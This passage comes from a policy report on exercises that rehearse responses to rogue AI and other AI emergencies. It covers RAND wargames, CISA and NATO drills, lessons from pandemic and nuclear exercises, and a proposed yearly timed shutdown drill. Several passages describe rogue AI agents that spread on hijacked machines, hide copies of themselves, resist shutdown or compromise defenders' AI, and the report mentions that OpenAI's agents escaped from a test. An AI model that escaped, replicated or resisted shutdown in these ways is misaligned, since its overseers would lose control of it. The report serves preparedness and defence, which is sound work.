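Police could eventually arrest the criminals in this scenario, which they can't do with a rogue AI. But the second turn is a fair rehearsal for one part of a loss of control, since a rogue AI on hijacked machines would also leave governments with no provider to pressure.

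### A virus, a propaganda campaign and a race

Some of the threats RAND has gamed most often would not end if AI were shut down. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Ten exercises involved 119 officials, analysts and other experts. The participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, but disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them.

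RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI and job losses. The campaign starts with propaganda and escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players again struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies. This lack of communication would matter just as much if a rogue AI were first detected at a city waterworks.

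In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, China starts a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within a year, and an American company then claims to have built it already. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players gave opposite advice on the same facts. Those who feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those more worried about safety would give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. In a real emergency, the advice a president gets may depend heavily on who is on the committee giving it.

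### Exercises with AI companies

The US cybersecurity agency CISA held the first joint government and industry simulation of a cyberattack on an AI system in June 2024. More than 50 people met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. They came from the US government, foreign governments and companies including Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. The main benefit was that CISA and the companies learned whom to call at each other's offices.

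A second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, as CISA explains in *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA published the final playbook in January 2025. It mainly helps companies and governments voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems, so it would be more useful for raising an alarm than for stopping a rogue AI. The contacts between companies and governments would matter more if the AI Kill Switch Act became law and CISA had to issue shutdown orders.

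The US Army invited 14 senior executives from technology firms to a half-day exercise at the Pentagon in April 2026. *Army Hosts AI Cyber Exercise With Industry Leaders* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the enemy in the scenario used AI to launch cyberattacks that changed faster than people could respond. The army wanted to find AI tools for its own defence and planned to test some within 30 to 90 days.

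AI companies also hold their own exercises, but little about them is public. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), which reprints an Axios report of October 2026, shows that the companies' planning is largely political. The executives expect a public revolt against their industry and are mainly trying to educate members of Congress before new laws follow. OpenAI said that its teams practise for a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

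Many insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. But Greg Notch of the security company Expel called Amodei's warning of an internet takeover "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI Disaster*.

### Games in which somebody plays the rival

In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology ran a simulation at a symposium in Washington. Some players represented US agencies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others represented China. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, then signs of foreign interference, and then a hint that China might have built human-level AI. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one player, Peter Huang, as saying afterwards that the government had "no plan, no manual" for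 any of this. Huang also thought it seemed impossible to write a plan that covered every such threat.

Intelligence Rising is a longer-running game about the years before an emergency. Four teams, usually two governments and two technology companies, compete to develop AI that would transform society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Each turn, they choose policies and research priorities without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep their own secret. Its facilitators, who include Gruetzemacher, ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, typically with 8 to 12 players.

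Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that cooperation was hard to achieve and that deception was common even after teams had signed agreements. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Teams regularly stole each other's model weights or research secrets. The losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Games that ended well almost always involved coordination between competitors.

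These results fit the earlier example of two distrustful governments, but they are hardly independent evidence for it. The three facilitators had helped design the game, and they decided on the spot whether players' policies succeeded and how safe an advanced AI turned out to be. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so the findings rest partly on memory. They acknowledge most of these weaknesses. Many players also came from circles already concerned about AI risk.

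People write or act out the adversary in nearly all these exercises. In *Red Kraken*, a game from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an AI agent played China instead. The agent first disrupted the contractors that move supplies for the US military. While the American side was defending many possible targets, it attacked undefended logistics software and targeted the information planners relied on, according to CSIS. The agent was playing a state and remained under the organisers' control. Still, players learn something from an opponent that looks for gaps that they can't learn from a fixed script.

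### No joint rehearsal in public view

News reports up to early December 2026 contain no example of several governments jointly rehearsing a response to a rogue AI, though governments may have held such an exercise in secret.

The nearest case is NATO's annual cyber defence exercise, Cyber Coalition. Twenty-nine member states and five partner countries took part in the round that ended on 4 December. *'There is real pressure'* (Irish Times, 2026) describes how teams defended virtual versions of their own countries against human attackers, who tried to cripple power grids, steal data and disrupt satellite signals. One of Ireland's two teams lost control of its grid for 10 to 15 minutes. Lawyers worked with the technicians on questions of international cooperation.

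The NATO exercise is much closer to a real response than a two-hour discussion is, but Alan Sewell, one of its lead planners, said that it does not currently use AI. Its planners have security and ethical concerns about doing so. The 34 countries therefore practise together without an AI opponent. RAND's scenarios do involve AI, but foreign governments are mostly absent from them.

| Exercise | Threat | Players | Countries at the table | Shutdown tried in practice |
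|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, four runs, 2025 | Rogue AI agents spreading worldwide | 50 officials and analysts | United States | No, only discussed |
| European exercises, three, published 2026 | Criminals using AI for cyberattacks | 15–20 senior officials in each | Germany, the Netherlands and France, in separate sessions | No |
| Viral Uplift, ten runs, published 2026 | Pandemic from an AI-designed virus | 119 officials and experts | United States | No |
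| Societal Warfare, seven runs, 2025–26 | Chinese propaganda and attacks on AI infrastructure | Former officials, academics, law students and researchers | United States | No |
| Two Moonshots, six runs, published 2025 | Race to human-level AI | Number not published | United States | No |
| CISA, two exercises, the first in 2024 | Cyberattack involving an AI system | More than 50 in the first | United States and unnamed foreign offices | None reported |
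| Institute for Security and Technology, 2025 | Possible loss of control at a laboratory | Symposium participants | Players represented the United States and China | No |
| Intelligence Rising, 43 games, 2020–24 | Race between states and companies | Usually 8–12 | Players represented the United States and China | No |
| US Army, 2026 | Enemy state using AI for cyberattacks | 14 executives, plus officials | United States | None reported |
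| AI companies' own planning, 2026 | Catastrophic cyberattack and its political effects | Company executives | None reported | None reported |
| Cyber Coalition, 2026 | Cyberattacks without AI | 1,300 or 1,800, depending on the report | 34 | No, but teams defended simulated networks |

The Irish Times puts the number of participants in Cyber Coalition at 1,800, but Fakti.bg's *NATO tests its cyber defenses with 1,300 specialists in Estonia* (2026) puts it at 1,300.

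No published account describes an exercise in which anyone switched off a real model, data centre or network. The best information on how long that takes still comes from OpenAI's nine-day shutdown in July 2026.

### What recurs and what the designers built in

Players in several exercises could not agree on what they were facing, often because the organisers withheld the answer. RAND did this in the first turn of Robot Insurgency, and the Institute for Security and Technology did it by giving players ambiguous intelligence. It is therefore unsurprising that players asked for better attribution. It is more informative that players wanted incompatible responses to different culprits, because the organisers did not dictate how they would react.

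Slow international cooperation came up in Robot Insurgency, the European exercises and the Societal Warfare games. None of these involved real governments negotiating with one another. Players may have been right that the talks would take too long, but they were largely reporting what they already believed about diplomacy. The delays in reporting SARS and COVID-19 are stronger evidence that international cooperation is slow.

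The finding that governments depend on AI companies for information has better support. It appeared in the European exercises and in Two Moonshots, and it is consistent with the Hugging Face breach. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* recommends that governments learn to evaluate advanced models themselves.

In every run of Robot Insurgency, at least some players thought defenders would need their own AI. The army started from the same assumption, and most of the security professionals Axios describes see AI as the only answer to dangerous open-weight models. But a rogue AI might compromise the defenders' AI too, and the players in these exercises had no way to test whether it could.

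RAND's exercises are also almost certain to identify missing capabilities and plans, because the notetakers listen for ones that players wish they had. Each report ends with a list of them. The list is a good guide to what experienced officials feel unprepared for, but it is not evidence that the items on it would work. For example, all four Robot Insurgency groups wanted targeted shutdowns, but nobody checked whether one would have stopped the agents.

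Four runs are also a very small sample. If only 47% of all possible groups would ask for targeted shutdowns, there would still be about a 5% chance that four randomly chosen groups would all do so (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The unanimous result therefore can't rule out that only about half of all groups would agree. RAND did not choose its players at random, which makes the result even harder to generalise.

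RAND's reports are not independent either. Gregory Smith is an author of the reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift, Societal Warfare and the economic games, and all of them use the same two-hour format. Some sessions may also be counted twice. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games and the economic report on another set of 26, but both include a scenario called Business and Civil Society. For the economic report, an internal AI tool combined the notes before people reviewed the result, so a recurring theme could partly reflect how the tool summarises.

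RAND could separate its players' judgement from its own assumptions by changing one feature of a scenario at a time. Smith and colleagues suggest something like this for future runs of Robot Insurgency, in which players might attribute the attack quickly or start with better-protected infrastructure. If players who could attribute the attack quickly still couldn't agree on a response, faster attribution would not be enough. RAND could also vary how far the AI has spread when the game begins, to find the point at which players run out of measures they are willing to order.

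## Whether rehearsing rare catastrophes works, and how often to do it

Nobody can compare an exercise on a rogue AI with a real response to one. But health services, nuclear regulators and astronomers have rehearsed rare disasters for decades, some of which later happened. Their experience suggests that exercises find faults fairly well but that organisations often don't fix them, which matters when deciding how often to hold exercises.

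### What each kind of exercise can show

In tabletops and other discussion exercises, people only talk through the response. In operation-based exercises, they carry out their part of it, usually in real time and with their normal equipment. Operation-based exercises include drills of a single task, functional exercises that link several control rooms, and full-scale exercises with staff at every level (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020, *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*).

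| Type | What people do | What it can reveal | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Talk through a scenario | Missing legal powers, disputed roles | Whether anyone can carry out the decisions, and how fast |
| Communication drill | Call or message duty officers | Wrong numbers, slow replies | Whether the people who answer decide well |
| Functional exercise | Run real control rooms against simulated events | Conflicting orders, incompatible software | The physical work at each site |
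| Full-scale test | Carry out the response at real sites | Actual times, broken equipment | What a real opponent would do |

Nearly all the exercises on AI emergencies so far have been discussions, which are cheap and suit a plan that is still a draft. England's health service requires hospitals to hold a discussion exercise every year, test their communications every six months, and hold a live exercise and a command-post exercise every three years. This pattern seems sensible because the cheapest tests check the details that go out of date fastest.

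### Why a game can't estimate the chance of success

One exercise session is enough for responders to discover that nobody knows how to reach the duty engineer at a cloud company, or that everyone assumed somebody else had a particular legal power. These gaps are in the responders' own preparation, so they matter whether the attacker is a criminal, an army or an AI.

The chance of success also depends on the opponent. Suppose there are only two kinds of rogue AI, one that spreads openly and one that hides, and that a plan would stop 80% of the first kind and 10% of the second. If 90% of rogue AIs spread openly, the plan succeeds in

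0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73% of cases.

Suppose a plan succeeds against 80% of AIs that spread openly and 10% of those that don't. If only 10% spread openly, it succeeds in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17% of cases. A hundred more sessions wouldn't show whether that share is right, because the organisers choose the opponent. Even the 80% and 10% success rates would be guesses, since a person decides what the AI does next. In their report on Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues make the more modest case that games help explore a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter.

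Drills can produce statistics about parts of a response. If duty officers answer 300 test calls in a row within ten minutes, the chance of a late answer is probably below 1%, by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for inspecting machines. But that figure applies only when the phones work, and a hostile AI might disable them.

### Feeling prepared and being prepared

Most research on exercises measures how participants felt afterwards. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that their exercise had left them better prepared. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes gains in knowledge and confidence, but notes that few studies have examined performance in real emergencies. Even in training for medical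 first responders, fewer than a third of the studies reviewed in *Preparing medical first responders for crises* measured performance, and researchers most often tested knowledge.

The United States has spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, according to *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*. But large health emergencies are so rare that researchers can do little statistical work on what predicts a good response.

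The Manchester Arena bombing came soon enough after two exercises for researchers to study their effect. A suicide bomber killed 22 people there on 22 May 2017, two months after local health services had rehearsed for mass casualties. In one exercise, 108 people, mainly commanders, talked through a scenario. In the other, hospitals and ambulance services handled 187 simulated casualties in real time. Skryabina and colleagues later surveyed 86 people who had responded to attacks that year, nearly all of them in Manchester. Of the 28 who had been in the real-time exercise, 24 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who had been in the discussion. The two groups overlap because some people had attended both exercises.

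The examples are persuasive. Managers used a new plan for distributing patients between hospitals because it had worked in the exercise. One participant had learned to keep operating theatres free for head injuries, and was sure this had changed decisions on the night.

But people who had taken part in an exercise rated their own and their organisation's performance about the same as people who hadn't. The two groups differed clearly only in how well they felt their training had prepared them. Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence", which seems too strong a description of volunteers' recollections. The survey may also have been too small to detect a real difference, and trained staff helped untrained colleagues, which would have narrowed the gap.

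The public inquiry into the bombing found that firefighters took more than two hours to reach the arena, partly because the police duty officer had too much to do and didn't keep the other services informed. An exercise a year earlier had shown that this officer could become overwhelmed, but nobody had fixed the problem.

### Two rehearsals for a pandemic

In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of Britain's response to an influenza pandemic. The exercise report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) records that 14 of them were still incomplete in June 2020, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic.

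The government had set up a board to act on the lessons, and its existence reassured Matt Hancock, the health secretary. But from November 2018 the board did not meet for a year, because officials had moved to preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. The Inquiry also blames bureaucracy and the loss of knowledge when staff changed jobs.

Cygnus also rehearsed the wrong problem, because its scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic, too late to practise stopping the virus. No British exercise before 2020 had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Implementing all 22 lessons from Cygnus would have helped hospitals and care homes, but probably would not have enabled the country to contain the disease. RAND's Robot Insurgency also starts too late to practise containment.

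The European Union also struggled to turn lessons from exercises into action. *Assessing public health preparedness and response in the European Union* (Utheim, Gawad and colleagues, 2023) examined reports on 17 exercises and two reviews of real events from 2005 to 2018. Those reports already contained eight of the ten early lessons that the European Commission drew from Covid-19. Only six of the 19 reports named who should follow up each recommendation, and none led to an action plan.

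The American exercise Crimson Contagion is a better test of whether exercises find the right faults. In August 2019, 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals spent four days responding to a simulated influenza pandemic. The *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that the Department of Health and Human Services, which published the report, was supposed to lead the response but had no way to direct other departments. It also found that the country couldn't make enough masks or other medical supplies, and that states didn't know how to request them from the federal government.

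All of this caused trouble within months. In March 2020 the White House put the disaster agency, FEMA, in charge of coordinating the response, and states were soon bidding against each other for masks. The exercise was wrong about at least one important matter, the availability of FEMA's disaster fund. Its report said the fund would probably be unavailable because the law doesn't define a pandemic as a major disaster, but in 2020 the president declared major disasters in all 50 states and used the fund anyway. Participants in a tabletop exercise can find an apparent gap in the law, but leaders under pressure may read the law differently.

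HHS finished its report on Crimson Contagion in January 2020, just before the COVID-19 pandemic, so the exercise is weak evidence about whether governments act on what they learn. At least one state seems to have acted quickly. In CNA's *How New Mexico Prepared for COVID-19*, officials discuss how the exercise shaped their response, though they are describing their own work.

Despite all this, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. It wants governments to publish a report within three months and an action plan within six. Britain held its next exercise, Pegasus, on three days between 18 September and 30 October 2025, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). This time the scenario was a new enterovirus, and participants practised the early stages too. But the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* schedules the full report for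 winter 2026, more than a year after the exercise. A recovery exercise planned for 2026 may explain part of the delay.

The World Health Organization has begun rehearsing for health emergencies across borders. More than 15 countries joined its two-day Exercise Polaris in April 2025, according to UTMB's *WHO Brings Countries Together to Test Collective Pandemic Response* (2025). A year later, Polaris II involved 26 countries and areas and more than 600 experts, who tested national emergency systems and the links between them (WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026)). Unlike a single large exercise, a series lets organizers check whether the faults found the year before have been fixed.

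### Nuclear accidents and asteroids

The International Atomic Energy Agency runs exercises called ConvEx to test the arrangements under its conventions on nuclear accidents. The simplest exercises check whether each country's contact point answers. The largest, ConvEx-3, simulates a severe accident for a day or more. Romania hosted the 2025 round, and more than 70 countries took part. ConvEx is probably the closest existing model for an international AI exercise, because the officials who would have to notify each other in a real accident take part and use the real communication system.

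Every American nuclear plant must hold an emergency exercise with state and local authorities every two years and vary the scenarios over an eight-year cycle. If an exercise goes badly enough, regulators can require another, and a plant without a workable emergency plan could eventually have to shut down. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in London faced no such penalty for missing its deadlines.

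Japan's government held a national nuclear drill every year, yet the country was still unprepared for the Fukushima disaster. In October 2010, Prime Minister Naoto Kan led a drill that simulated a cooling failure at the Hamaoka plant. Five months later, a tsunami knocked out the cooling at Fukushima. The local emergency centre, about five kilometres from the plant, lost power and most of its communications, and its staff had to abandon it. A parliamentary inquiry found that the drills had not prepared anyone for a severe accident combined with a natural disaster.

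Asteroid specialists rehearse an imaginary impact at a conference every two years. In 2021 the scenario gave them only six months' warning, and they concluded that no spacecraft could be ready in time. Astronomers also practise on real objects. In 2020 and 2021 they treated the well-known asteroid Apophis as a new discovery, to see how quickly they would recognise a danger.

An international network issued a real warning in January 2025, when the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 passed the agreed threshold of 1%. The estimate peaked at about 3% in February and fell almost to zero within days as new observations arrived. The procedure worked, but astronomers track asteroids every night and may not have needed the exercises.

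In 2022 NASA tested a defence against asteroids by crashing a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos, which shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Engineers can use that result to predict what would happen to another asteroid, since asteroids follow known physical laws and don't try to avoid a collision. Successfully shutting down one AI system would be much less useful for predicting whether a shutdown would work on the next.

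### When an exercise does harm

An exercise can create unwarranted confidence. In 2002 the US armed forces held a $250 million war game in which Paul Van Riper, a retired general, commanded the enemy and sank much of the simulated American fleet in a surprise attack. Thousands of people were waiting to practise the later stages, so the organisers restored the ships and restricted what the enemy could do. Van Riper stepped down in protest. An observer who saw only the end of the exercise would have learned little about how the fleet could lose.

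Leaks are another risk. Government Technology reports that Crimson Contagion papers marked "internal government use only" reached the press in March 2020. Readers probably benefited in that case, but a leaked report on an AI exercise might show which power station nobody could reach. Conspiracy theorists also used Event 201, a pandemic exercise held in New York in October 2019, as false evidence that its organisers had planned Covid-19.

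Too much secrecy also does damage. The body that represents English councils obtained the Cygnus report only after somebody else went to court in 2020. Governments could publish response times and legal gaps while withholding details of particular sites.

The worst outcome of an exercise is that somebody mistakes it for a real emergency. In January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii heard a drill message that included the words "this is not a drill", believed it, and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. Officials took 38 minutes to send a correction.

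### The false alarm of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the US nuclear bomber and missile force. It came from a recorded test and training scenario that had got into the live warning system.

Officers began an emergency conference to assess the threat. About ten fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada. The aircraft from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

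Meanwhile, officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, none of which had detected a missile. Within about six minutes they knew the alarm was false. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, citing a US diplomatic account from the time, reports that the air-defence aircraft carried no nuclear weapons and that no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert level. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev still complained to President Jimmy Carter about the danger. Investigators could not reproduce exactly how the scenario had reached the live system, and NORAD moved its software testing to a separate site.

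The officers caught the mistake because the satellites and radars did not depend on the computer that displayed the false attack. AI could weaken such checks, according to Eurasia Review. In its hypothetical example, one AI assistant summarises an imaginary missile strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to recommend a response. The label marking the strike as an exercise disappears along the way, and an officer sees three reports that seem to confirm one another. Organisers should keep the label attached to every copy and give exercise software permissions that expire. They should also remove a label to see whether anyone notices.

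An exercise that used a real AI agent as the enemy would add a danger that NORAD didn't face, because the agent might escape, as OpenAI's agents escaped from their test.

### The dispute over Able Archer 83

Exercises can also alarm people who aren't taking part. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a command-post exercise in which staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner two months earlier, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. During the exercise, Soviet commanders took unusual precautions, including putting some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

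In a 1990 review, a US presidential advisory board concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared the exercise was cover for a real attack, and that relations might have been on a "hair trigger". The board considered it fortunate that Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, had advised against raising Western alert levels in response. Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who spied for Britain, also reported serious fear in Moscow.

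Other experts think the danger is largely a myth. The historian Simon Miles used records from former Soviet allies to argue in 2020 that their intelligence services knew Able Archer was an exercise and that there was no war scare. US intelligence analysts had also concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war.

There is good evidence that the precautions were taken, and the dispute is mostly about why. Many of the Soviet records that might settle it remain closed. The available evidence falls well short of supporting popular accounts in which the world came within minutes of nuclear war. But planners don't need to settle the question, because giving notice of an exercise has so few drawbacks that it is worth doing even if the risk was small.

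In 1986 European states, the Soviet Union, the United States and Canada agreed to announce large military exercises 42 days ahead. The agreement applied to exercises with many troops in the field, so it probably would not have covered Able Archer. It also would not cover a rehearsal in which a few hundred officials and officers disconnected military networks. Governments practising for an AI emergency would need a separate rule requiring them to tell rivals the dates and invite observers.

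### How often to rehearse

Existing exercises follow very different rhythms.

| Field | Exercise | Usual interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Smaller ConvEx tests of contact points and messages | Several a year |
| Nuclear | American plants with state and local authorities | 2 years |
| Nuclear | ConvEx-3 | 3–5 years (most recently 2017, 2021 and 2025) |
| Cyber | NATO's Cyber Coalition; Locked Shields and Crossed Swords in Estonia | 1 year |
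| Cyber | Cyber Europe; Cyber Storm in the United States | About 2 years, with gaps |
| Asteroids | Planetary Defense Conference scenario | 2 years |
| Asteroids | NASA and FEMA tabletop | Irregular (2013, 2014, 2016, 2022 and 2024) |
| Pandemics | WHO's Polaris | 1 year so far |
| Pandemics | Largest UK-wide exercises | About 9 years (2007, 2016 and 2025) |

Staff turnover is a strong argument for a yearly exercise. If 30% of the officials on a response team change jobs each year, 70% of those who practised together remain after one year and only about 34% (0.7³) after three. If the plan depends on four particular people, the chance that all four remain is about 24% (0.7⁴) after one year and about 1% after three.

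People who stay also forget what they learned. Those who learn resuscitation lose much of the skill within a year, often within a few months. One hospital worker in Manchester, who had taken part in an exercise two months earlier, panicked for the first couple of minutes, then found a card listing the steps and followed it. The worker was unsure whether the response would have gone as well six months after the exercise. Written instructions can therefore replace some practice if somebody keeps them current and on paper.

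AI changes faster than either. Models became so much better at copying themselves in a single year that a scenario written three years ago would have far too weak an opponent. Cyber exercises have begun to adapt. *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) describes how more than 250 people from over 40 countries met in Tallinn in November for Crossed Swords, an exercise meant to test how AI changes cyber operations. The opponent needs updating every year, but phone lists and legal powers don't become obsolete with each new model.

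Cost and fatigue are reasons not to hold a large exercise every year. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry accepts that exercises are expensive and distract ministers from more urgent work. Many governments don't manage to hold them regularly even for diseases. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness* reports that only about half of the first 15 European countries assessed in one programme held regular exercises.

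The more serious objection to frequent exercises is that organisations need time to fix the faults they find. Britain had completed only eight of the Cygnus lessons after more than three and a half years, so a yearly Cygnus would have found most of the same faults in 2017, 2018 and 2019. A fixed date for the next exercise might have forced ministers to explain the delay, which is probably the best reason to set one. This works only if the results go to somebody who can demand fixes, such as a parliament or a regulator.

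A mix of intervals would fit this evidence better than a single one. Governments could test their contact points without warning every few months, hold a short functional exercise every year, and attempt a full-scale test every three years. The yearly exercise should be small enough that the same staff can spend most of the year fixing the problems it reveals.

### What a yearly exercise should measure

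The organisers would first choose a harmless program to stand in for the dangerous AI that responders have to stop. It would run on machines set aside in each participating country. An outside team would place the copies, including some on cloud machines rented under an ordinary customer's name, and would not tell the responders how many there were. Each stage would be timed. The times below are invented.

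| Stage | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | One government's duty officer receives the evidence | Every other government has confirmed receipt | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| Decide | The last government has confirmed | Every government has issued a valid legal order | 14 hours | 6 hours |
| Stop | The last order goes out | Inspectors confirm that all copies have stopped | 17 hours | 4 hours |
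| Restore | The last copy has stopped | The service runs again on machines that a second team has checked | 60 hours | 30 hours |

In year 1 the governments take 36 hours to stop the system. If a real AI's copies doubled every 12 hours, there would be eight times as many by the time it was stopped. In year 2 the governments take 12 hours, so the number would only double. Decisions account for 14 of the 36 hours in year 1, so better monitoring would save less time than agreeing beforehand who may sign an order.

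The results should include the slowest country's time as well as the average, because copies that survive in one country can spread again. They should also include the number of hidden copies the responders missed, since missing even one leaves the shutdown incomplete, however quickly they stopped the others.

Participants will be tempted to put their best staff on duty to make the times look good. The organisers could prevent this by telling the public and rival armed forces which two-week period the exercise will fall in, but keeping the starting hour secret. They could also replace some senior officials with their deputies halfway through and switch off the usual phones and email for part of the exercise. Before any new scenario, the outside team would retest last year's faults with different staff. If most of the faults remain, the governments should cancel the new scenario and spend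 the time on repairs.

In a separate discussion, security experts could play the AI freely, under a rule that organisers may not overturn a successful attack. This would be meant to find moves the planners had missed, and the number of wins would not show how likely a real AI is to succeed. The measured times are also limited as a guide, because nothing in the timed exercise fights back. A group of governments that needs 36 hours to stop a harmless program should expect to need longer against an AI that is trying to survive.
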